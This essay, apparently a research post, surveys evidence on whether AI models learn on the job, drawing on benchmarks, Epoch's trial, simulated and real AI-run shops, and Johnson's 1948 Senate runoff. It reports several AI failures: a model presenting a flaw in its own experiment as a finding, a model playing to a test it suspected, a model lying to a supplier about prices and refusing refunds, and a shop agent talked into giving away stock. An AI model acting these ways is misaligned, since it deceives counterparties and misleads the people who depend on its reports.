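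Patel was mostly describing a current failure when he complained about his transcript tools, but he later gave a reason for it, that notes can't hold what experience teaches. The Earthborne Rangers results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the newer models improved at a long and fairly complicated task over only ten playthroughs, with their weights fixed.

His argument is stronger if it is about skills that are hard to put into words. A player can write down that it helps to deal with a dangerous animal before starting a mission, or that a certain deck works badly, and a later reader can follow the advice. Nobody knows how much of a video editor's taste could be passed on in writing. Ten playthroughs would also take an experienced person only 20 to 40 hours, about a week of work, and each one starts from the same position. Amodei and Patel were arguing about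 six months on a job where the situation keeps changing.

It is also unclear why the models improved. In July, Epoch thought that focused training could probably raise scores on this game and others like it, and that the companies hadn't made it a priority. If a company had since trained a model on similar games, that would raise the model's starting level but not necessarily its learning gain. Training on repeated attempts with notes in between would be more likely to raise the gain, as similar training did for AdA, and that would support the optimists. A general improvement in reading long texts and following written advice could also raise the gain.

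Optimists should also be careful about drawing conclusions from this success, because a model can learn a card game from practice and still fall short as a colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including Fable 5.2, which had learned the game from practice. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

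Longer runs of the card game would test Patel's prediction that learning from notes soon levels off. Epoch gave up its runs of 18 playthroughs in September, before the three models in Ou's report came out. Repeating those runs with Neon, Carbon and Fable 5.2 would show whether the models keep improving or level off, as one version of AdA did.

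## Professional assignments done one after another

Each new assignment in a job usually differs from the earlier ones, unlike playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, which all start from the same position. The worker therefore has to judge which earlier lessons still apply. In 2026, several research groups tested whether models benefit from this kind of experience. The models did benefit, but much of the benefit was that they started faster and avoided basic mistakes.

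*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of assignments, each with a pattern that an agent can discover only by doing the work. Two or three experts in each field checked that the assignments were realistic and that early ones taught something useful for later ones.

| Series | Assignments | What experience can reveal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
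| Mapping radio transmitters from scans | 90 | Transmitters that happen to be silent now | 24% |
| Estimating survival from studies of a fictional disease | 20 | Factors that predict survival in every study | 7% |
| Answering questions from an undocumented database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | 25% |
| Playing poker against opponents with fixed habits | 120 | How each opponent plays | 3% |
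| Forecasting a furniture retailer's sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects that groups of products share | 71% |

The gain is the learning gain as a share of the improvement that was possible. If an agent averages *a* with its earlier experience and *b* when it starts each assignment afresh, and the maximum is *m*, then

*G* = (*a* − *b*)/(*m* − *b*).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale up to 1 is a gain of 50 per cent. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full record of its earlier work. This system had the highest average gain of the 12 systems, at 25.4 per cent. Almost half of that average comes from the sales forecasts, where the agent sees only one shop's sales for one year at a time, so simply keeping the old data is a large advantage.

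The percentages also understate how much the agents learned, because no learner could reach the maximum. In the database series, a perfect score requires answering every question without looking anything up. In the radio series, the scoring counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although some hardly transmit until the last third.

### Learning an undocumented database

In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. Nobody tells it what the tables contain. Asawa and colleagues abbreviated the column names and made the categories inconsistent. For example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two categories are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers. A correct answer after *q* queries scores 1 − *q*/15, and a wrong answer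 scores 0.

For question 8, the agent has to count the verified purchases in electronics. If it has already worked out that "g2" means electronics and that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases, it needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent new to the database needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

That difference is small, but the gains over the whole series were much larger. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55 per question with experience and 0.21 without it. In another set-up with Sonnet, Asawa and colleagues noticed that the agent often scored zero without experience but seldom did with it. Knowing the database helped the agent more by preventing failure than by saving queries.

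After question 20, the database changes, and the agent has to detect the change. A new column holds updated prices for electronics, but the old price column remains, so a query that worked before still runs and returns a plausible but wrong number. Models often kept relying on their early assumptions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Agents could also change their minds too easily. In the sales series, one agent reacted to the latest result instead of weighing it against earlier years. It first decided that it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. One round later, it decided that it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year.

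### Full history and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways for a model to retain experience. With full history, the model receives a record of everything that has happened so far. With a notepad, it writes notes as it works and receives them at the next step. Mem0 is software that automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each assignment. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

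| How the system keeps experience | Average gain with GPT-5.4 | Average gain with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| ACE | 8.6% | |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems fits the notepads and ACE, which also cost more than three times as much to run, but not Mem0. Mem0 matched full history on average gain and did better on the database, where the useful knowledge consists of short facts. The differences are also uncertain, because the researchers ran each system five times with experience (Codex once) but only once without it.

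Full history probably does well because the model can wait until it sees the next assignment to decide what matters. A model that takes notes has to decide beforehand, and if a note turns out to be wrong, the data behind it may be gone. In the radio series, full history raised GPT-5.4's total score from about 20 to 46 out of 90, while ACE left it at 20, perhaps because a playbook of general lessons is poorly suited to storing exact frequencies. Notes can even hurt performance, as when Sonnet won almost two thirds less at poker with its notepad than when it played each hand afresh.

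Keeping the full history is practical for a series of at most 120 short assignments, but not for a job that lasts months. The newest of these models came out in April 2026, and later models took better notes in Epoch's card game, so the advantage of full history may have narrowed since then.

### An exam with locked levels

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task has five assignments, or levels. In one task, a team makes chips with an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then uses the list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the patched design for a security review, and writes a notice of known faults for customers.

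An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Another agent grades each submission against a checklist, and the submission must satisfy every item to pass. The agents worked through all 120 tasks in order. Their weights stayed fixed, but they kept whatever notes and skills their harness allowed.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run, it received feedback after a failed submission and could revise its work once. It passed 47.7 per cent of levels in that run and completed all five levels in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

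These figures are weak evidence about learning because a level that an agent never reaches counts as failed. An agent that fails level one is therefore scored as failing all five. The results look quite different when they include only the levels that Opus 5 attempted, as shown here for the run with feedback.

| Level | Average checklist items | Attempted | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
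| 1 | 19 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 22 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 26 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 31 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 37 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 levels it attempted, or 76 per cent. Later levels have longer checklists. If an agent had a 98 per cent chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, it would pass a 19-item level 68 per cent of the time and a 37-item level 47 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore learn a good deal from the early levels and still do worse on the later ones.

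Opus 5's fairly steady pass rate doesn't prove that it learned, either. By level five it was working only on tasks in which it had already passed four levels, and these were probably the tasks that suited it best. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring what agents carry from one task to another would take a second run, with the agent's memory reset before each task. Their design would also allow a test within a task. Because they can supply the files needed to start at any level, they could compare an agent that had done the first three levels with one that started at level four with the same files.

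Feedback and one revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The feedback names only the part of the checklist that the agent failed, so the agent has to find the mistake itself. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and finished 23 tasks instead of 8. Models seem able to use criticism, but a second attempt without feedback might also have helped, and the study did not test that. The harness made a bigger difference than the feedback. In the runs with feedback, the same six models averaged 28.2 per cent in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw.

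### Faster starts in machine-learning research

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared agents that kept their conversation and files from one task to the next with agents that started every task afresh. The exam lacks this comparison, though it covers a broader field. Both kinds of agent worked through the same series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting road traffic or finding an equation that fits some data. They usually had 30 minutes per task to write code, train models and choose a final solution, which the researchers scored on hidden data.

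The researchers scored the speed of the search as well as the final result. If *R*(*t*) is the score of the best solution found by time *t*, and *B* is the time allowed, the speed score is

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *R*(*t*) d*t*.

*R*(*t*) is zero until the agent has a working solution. Suppose two agents each find one solution worth 80 points, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12. Their final results are equal, but their speed scores are 80 × 27/30 = 72 and 80 × 18/30 = 48.

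| Agent | Effect of experience on speed score | Effect on final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with much better ones. Experience raised scores by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the deadline, mostly because the first solution came sooner or was better. Kimi K3, for instance, had a working solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage.

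An employee who has done similar projects also starts faster, because the tools and old code are at hand. This is a real benefit when time is short, and in the artificial series it generally grew as the agents completed more tasks. But Patel was complaining about something else, that his tools' judgement didn't improve, and these experiments provide little evidence that experience improves a research agent's judgement. (The researchers ran most of the comparisons only once.)

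They also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. In a series on energy systems, they cleared the agents' memory before each task and gave them only cards summarising earlier experiments, from either the same series or an unrelated one. Relevant cards gave Opus 5 and both GPT models better first solutions than unrelated cards did, but lowered their speed scores. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Sonnet had kept a lesson without learning when the lesson applied, as had the models that relied on old facts about the database.

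### One assignment lasting twelve hours

Thirty minutes leaves little time to learn within a task. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, according to ByteDance's records. An agent can test its work any number of times and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments.

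An agent's best score can rise through luck alone if it makes enough attempts. To account for this, the researchers compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The continuous run clearly benefited from more than repeated attempts, but learning may account for only part of the 6.9-point difference because that run could also keep its half-finished work.

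In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave, a ripple in space, from two merging black holes. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. It used the judge's feedback to identify its main weakness, the estimate of the black holes' speed and separation, and concentrated on that. Within about an hour, its score for this part rose from 64.2 to 89.0. It then moved on and corrected the remaining errors. Over the whole run, its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

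Opus 4.8 also did better here when it could retain more of the record, with a context window of one million tokens rather than 200,000. The gain was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though it could save notes and files in both cases. This supports the finding that full history is hard to replace.

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's progress closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ/(1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*),

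where *S*ₘₐₓ is the level that the score approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time taken to reach half of it, and *β* is the steepness of the rise. ByteDance Seed presents this as a scaling law, though other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, with only 0.4 of a point coming in the last two hours.

Patel would predict this levelling off for a model with fixed weights. However, people also run out of improvements to make on a single project, and *EdgeBench* has no human learning curves for comparison. Newer models also improved much faster within a task. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were about equally good, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025.

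### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and judged the results as it would an employee's. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger trial. It consisted of 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The researchers scored each result against a list of requirements, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

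The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so they may have done less than 65 per cent of the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Hong and colleagues add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results had an employee submitted it. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

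In the worst of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported this as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher who knew nothing about the organisation would still have suspected the set-up first. Astra failed to check it, and checking is a skill that the optimists hope varied RL will teach.

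Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design is closer to what Patel has in mind. Epoch gave the model many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. The model did not pick up the taste behind the examples. This taste may be tacit knowledge of the kind a new designer acquires from months of corrections, though avoiding clutter is also ordinary good design. A more direct test would be to give the model the designer's corrections after each chart and see whether its tenth chart was better than its first.

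Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The improvement came with a better model that had not yet had any experience of working at Epoch. This fits the optimists' expectation that training before release will enable models to do more and more office work, but it leaves open whether a model can learn the rest on the job.

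## Running a shop in simulation and in reality

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had language models run simulated vending machines and real shops since early 2025. Shopkeeping is therefore one of the few business skills for which researchers can compare a simulation with a real trial. In the simulator, the best model now turns $500 into an average of more than $16,000 within a year. The real shops have done worse, but only some of their failures are related to a lack of experience.

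### A simulated year

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, introduced the simulator in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The individual steps in running a vending machine are easy, so the test mainly measures whether a model can keep doing them sensibly for a long time. Early models often got worse as a run went on.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its spot in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, and moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or swap the goods after a deal, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can close, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance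 at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count.

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Most of these scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those for Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about results that Andon Labs posted in November. The best score has risen by about $820 a month. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so scores could still rise a lot.

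According to Andon Labs, the top models work at a steady pace all year and get low prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, so general ability is not enough. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test and remembered from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, but the score clearly reflects the model's beliefs about the test as well as its business sense.

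The simulator can also reward conduct that might ruin a real shop. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and not got. The rival matched the false price. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds to customers. A company that used the bank balance as its only reward in RL might therefore teach a model to cheat. But a model can score well without cheating. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned far more than Opus 5.5.

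### Claude's shop in an office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

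The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Buying a large batch and selling it at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For about a day, Claudius also insisted it was a person in a blue blazer, and Anthropic never worked out why.

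Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran it, it expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, and stock records that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also take payment before placing an order. Above all, its instructions now required it to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became realistic.

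Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash, which probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suggests that Cash had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

Customers who wanted to cause trouble still could. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius without evidence that a whole department had backed his choice, and Claudius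 ended up announcing that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters also tested the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

### A boutique and a café

By 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch post in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to make a profit there. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that the shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

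Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it ran the shop poorly in other ways. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes empty windows, no sign outside, no price tags, and many candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not achieve it. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September and found no other customers on a sunny afternoon. The $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the model.

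It is unclear how much of this was Luna's own work. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, says that Luna makes most daily decisions without human input, but the SFGate reporter wrote that people had to approve every decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt as if he were running the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist, and he sometimes ignored its requests. The shop's results could make Luna look better or worse than it is, depending on whether staff quietly fixed problems or ignored good instructions.

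Andon Labs also gave an agent named Mona a café to run in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business was brisk early on. That doesn't mean the café made a profit, and some customers may have come for the novelty. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

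### Where the simulator and the shops differ

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Sales follow a formula that includes price | A free drink in the next fridge can make any price too high |
| Stock | Snacks and drinks for one machine | Anything customers ask for, or anything that might suit a neighbourhood |
| Suppliers | Some cheat, bargain hard, deliver late or close | Andon Labs played the wholesaler in the first office shop; later, a person approved each purchase |
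| Customers | Buy or don't buy, and sometimes demand refunds | Argue for discounts, invent facts, propose contracts and steal |

The simulator's suppliers are harder to deal with than the first office shop's were, but its customers are much easier. A model could learn to bargain well with wholesalers in the simulator and still let a persuasive customer in a real office talk it into giving products away.

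Many of the real failures came from situations that the simulator lacked. It doesn't include a chat channel where hundreds of customers can coax the agent, votes, onion contracts or a kitchen without a stove. It also credits card payments automatically, so it could not have exposed the invented Venmo account. Designers can add such situations once they know about them. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the second version because of what had happened with its real machines. It had seven of these by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Designers can keep improving a simulator this way indefinitely, but it will always lack the tricks that customers have only just thought of.

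Other mistakes were in tasks that any shop simulator includes. An agent in Vending-Bench also has to sell for more than it paid, charge more when demand is high, and avoid buying what nobody wants. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 on a citrus fruit. Luna's candles are at least partly a similar failure. Practice in a simulator could plausibly reduce such mistakes. Anthropic suggested in its first report that RL could reward good business decisions, but it did not train a special shopkeeping model for the second phase.

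Tools and instructions caused some of the other failures. Anthropic had told Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) attributes Luna's attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan to system errors. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also forgot a staff policy it had written, and someone had to remind it before it dealt with a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Better records might have kept Luna from forgetting the policy, though a good manager would remember it without them.

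Some failures had several causes, so counting how many failures had each cause would be misleading. Claudius lost money on the tungsten cubes because customers had created a strange new demand, it didn't check what the cubes cost, and its stock records didn't show the cost. In the second phase, the shop made a profit on some kinds of cube. By then the records showed the cost, the instructions required research, and Andon Labs had bought a laser engraver that made the cubes cheaper to customise.

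### What the shops say about experience

In these trials, no model ran both the simulator and a real shop with the same tools. Claudius started on a model from early 2025, while the top models on Vending-Bench came out in autumn 2026. Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because many of them were trying to make the agent misbehave. Andon Market has to cover a shop lease and staff wages, whereas a simulated machine costs $2 a day. No human manager ran any of these shops under the same conditions, and a new boutique with an experienced owner might also lose money for its first five months. Andon Labs moved on to a harder business once the models could manage the easier one, so the latest real trial may keep looking like a failure however much the models improve.

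Most of the mistakes don't support the idea that shopkeeping requires lived experience, though someone who agrees with Patel might read the losses that way. A person who had never worked in a shop would know to put up a sign and to find out what a metal cube costs before selling it. Claude had certainly read enough to know this too. An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was issuing them again.

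Claudius had the knowledge but soon stopped acting on it. This fits Patel's original complaint, that models don't improve as they work, better than his later argument that their training lacks the necessary knowledge. Anthropic blames Claude's training, which it says makes the model so eager to help that it treats customers as a friend would. If that is right, more shopkeeping experience would help less than training the model to refuse requests.

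The choice of stock at Andon Market is better evidence for Patel. A good buyer has a feel for what people on a particular street will want. In RetailOwner, Backlund says Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately, but turning a profit may also take "a strategic element". The strategic element could be tacit knowledge, or it could be ordinary planning, which newer models may do better. Running the same shop with a stronger model would help show which it is.

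The improvement in the office shop suggests that better models, tools and written procedures can replace a good deal of experience. The second phase was far more successful, even though nobody had trained Claude's weights on the shop's first month. It's hard to tell which change mattered most, because Anthropic made several at about the same time and its employees were also growing tired of haggling. The company gives much of the credit to the procedures, which it compares to institutional memory.

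But those procedures came from Anthropic's staff, who watched Claudius fail, worked out why, and wrote down what it should do next time. Some necessary lessons came from running the shop, as Patel would expect, but Claudius could use them without having learned them itself. A lesson like "check the cost before you quote a price" is easy to write as an instruction. The lessons covered only mistakes that people had already seen, which is why the onion contract got so far.

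An agent that wrote its own procedures would be more impressive. Anthropic could let one copy of Claudius revise its rules every month, keep another on the original rules, and send both the same kinds of customer. If the first copy began to outperform the second and kept doing so, it would be learning the job from its own experience without any change to its weights.

### Why a shop is an easy case

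A shopkeeper who raises a price on Monday can see by the weekend whether sales have fallen. Most mistakes cost little, and the same decision soon comes round again. Some effects take longer to appear. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that in shop simulations, a seller's choices affect stock and cash "long after they are made". But a developer can run a whole simulated year with GPT-6 Sol for $104 in fees, and can repeat it as often as it likes.

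The founder of a rocket company might choose an engine in the first year and not find out for several more years whether the choice was right. If the first launch fails, the cause could be the engine, a supplier, a rushed test or a manager hired long before. Few founders get many attempts, and nobody can replay the company's history. A useful simulator would have to predict how investors, engineers and regulators would respond to a rocket that doesn't exist yet. Good results in running a shop would therefore be weak evidence that a model could run such a company.

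Bad results are more informative, because feedback comes quickly and so slow feedback can't explain them. Screens inside Andon Market show its sales to the dollar, so the shop had been collecting evidence of what people would buy since April. Yet in September the SFGate reporter still found a hodgepodge of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, with hardly any snacks.

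## Lyndon Johnson in 1948: what political judgement is made of

Elections give far less feedback than shops do, since a candidate for the United States Senate may get one result in six years. Patel used Johnson's Senate campaign to show how much the AI companies are counting on. If RL generalises as well as they hope, a model dropped into Texas politics in 1948 could give better advice on winning the seat than Johnson could. The example only partly supports the claim that some knowledge is missing from every training set, because Johnson's skill combined very different things, some of which have been in print for decades.

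### The defeat of 1941 and the runoff of 1948

Johnson first ran for the Senate in a special election in June 1941, when he was a 32-year-old congressman. According to Texas Public Radio's *Pass The Politics Pappy*, he led Governor W. Lee O'Daniel by a little more than 5,000 votes with 96 per cent of the vote counted, and newspapers declared him the winner. Then late ballot boxes arrived from East Texas. The Texas Almanac (1943) gives the final totals as 175,590 for O'Daniel and 174,279 for Johnson, a margin of 1,311. If the whole change came from ballots still uncounted, O'Daniel must have won those ballots by about 27 percentage points over Johnson, although the two were nearly tied statewide.

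In parts of Texas at that time, a political boss could tell election officials what total to report. If a campaign announced the votes from its friendly counties early, its opponent knew what total to beat and could add just enough votes in its own counties if they reported later. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Document 104-26*, a history of the vice-presidents, Johnson lost because he announced his tallies too soon and O'Daniel's side "found" the votes it needed.

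Johnson had to give up his seat in the House to run for the Senate again in 1948. Coke Stevenson, a popular former governor, won 40 per cent of the vote in the Democratic primary in July, and Johnson won 34. Nobody had a majority, so the two met in a runoff on 28 August. The winner was practically certain of the Senate seat, because Republicans hardly ever won in Texas.

*Texas Bandits*, Matteson's student history of the campaign, describes how Johnson prepared for a close count. He asked friendly officials to hold back their totals until the official result was out. His most important ally was George Parr, a boss who controlled several counties in South Texas. Johnson's men also watched the polling stations for a week, while Stevenson told his supporters to watch only on the Sunday. One campaign insider claimed that Johnson tapped Stevenson's telephones to learn when Stevenson's men asked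 a county for more votes.

The lead changed hands several times. On Thursday 2 September, Stevenson was 362 votes ahead and seemed to have won. The next day, officials in the town of Alice announced about 200 more votes from a precinct known as Box 13, nearly all of them for Johnson. (Matteson gives 202 for Johnson and one for Stevenson, while other accounts give 200 and two.) Duval County, Parr's home, also corrected its figures. Johnson won the final count by 87 votes, 494,191 to 494,104.

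The evidence of fraud is strong. The extra names on the Box 13 list were in alphabetical order, and the ink and handwriting differed from the rest. Matteson reports that investigators found only 11 of these voters, all of whom said they hadn't voted. Almost thirty years later, Luis Salas, the election judge for Box 13, admitted the fraud. "Johnson did not win that election; it was stolen for him," he said in an interview printed in the Clovis News-Journal. According to the Boerne Star, Salas said Parr had ordered the extra votes.

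Nobody knows who would have won an honest count. Spradlin's *The Crucible of Texas Politics* (2011) concludes that tens of thousands of votes were manipulated on both sides. Robert Caro tells the story most fully in *Means of Ascent* (1990), a volume of his biography of Johnson. But a reviewer in *The Southwestern Historical Quarterly, Volume 94* called it part of a "morality play" in which Johnson stands for everything wrong with American politics and Stevenson is the hero.

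### What one defeat could teach

Johnson needed only one defeat to learn to be careful about reporting early, which seems to support Patel's view that people need very little experience. But he could have drawn several other lessons from the same defeat. Johnson had announced his candidacy on the White House steps, and Matteson thinks he also learned that looking like a strong supporter of President Roosevelt hurt him in Texas. Texas Public Radio mentions a third explanation, that the liquor and horse-racing lobbies helped O'Daniel because they wanted him out of the state. Johnson would have won if 656 of O'Daniel's voters had chosen him instead, so any of these causes could have been decisive.

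No one could tell from the 1948 victory which lesson was right, because Johnson had changed too much at once. He moved to the right, campaigned by helicopter, spent more than a million dollars, commissioned weekly polls and broadcast across the state almost every day. If 44 of his voters had chosen Stevenson, he would have lost. Almost anything that won him a few dozen votes was therefore decisive, so the result doesn't help rank his methods.

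The lesson about reporting was easier than the others because Johnson could see how the trick worked. He already understood how bosses delivered votes, and he had watched the count turn against him after his own totals were public. Most of what he needed was background knowledge, and the defeat showed him which part he had neglected. A model trained on text about Texas politics has much of the same background.

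It wouldn't even have needed the defeat, because Edgar Shelton Jr., whose father was Parr's lawyer, had described the danger in a 1946 master's thesis at the University of Texas. He imagined a close race for senator or governor in which the bosses near the Mexican border waited for the rest of the state to report and then sent in just enough votes to win. He thought this had probably not happened yet.

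Parr's counties, though, reported most of their 1948 votes early and kept the ability to find more. In Caro's account, which RealClearInvestigations' *Investigative Classics Landslide Lyndon by Robert Caro* (2018) quotes at length, Duval County reported 4,195 votes for Johnson and 38 for Stevenson on election night. The next day, its officials discovered another 427 votes, 425 of them for Johnson. In the U.S. Senate's simpler version, Johnson held back his tallies, and a reader who took only "report late" from it would miss how votes were added after the first count.

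Knowing the lesson was not enough either. Stevenson could learn as much from the 1941 count as Johnson could, and Matteson thinks Stevenson suspected that Johnson would try something. But he stopped watching too soon, and he no longer had Parr on his side.

### Four accounts of knowledge that is hard to pass on

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about why expertise like Johnson's is hard to write down. The reasons they give matter here because only some also apply to machines.

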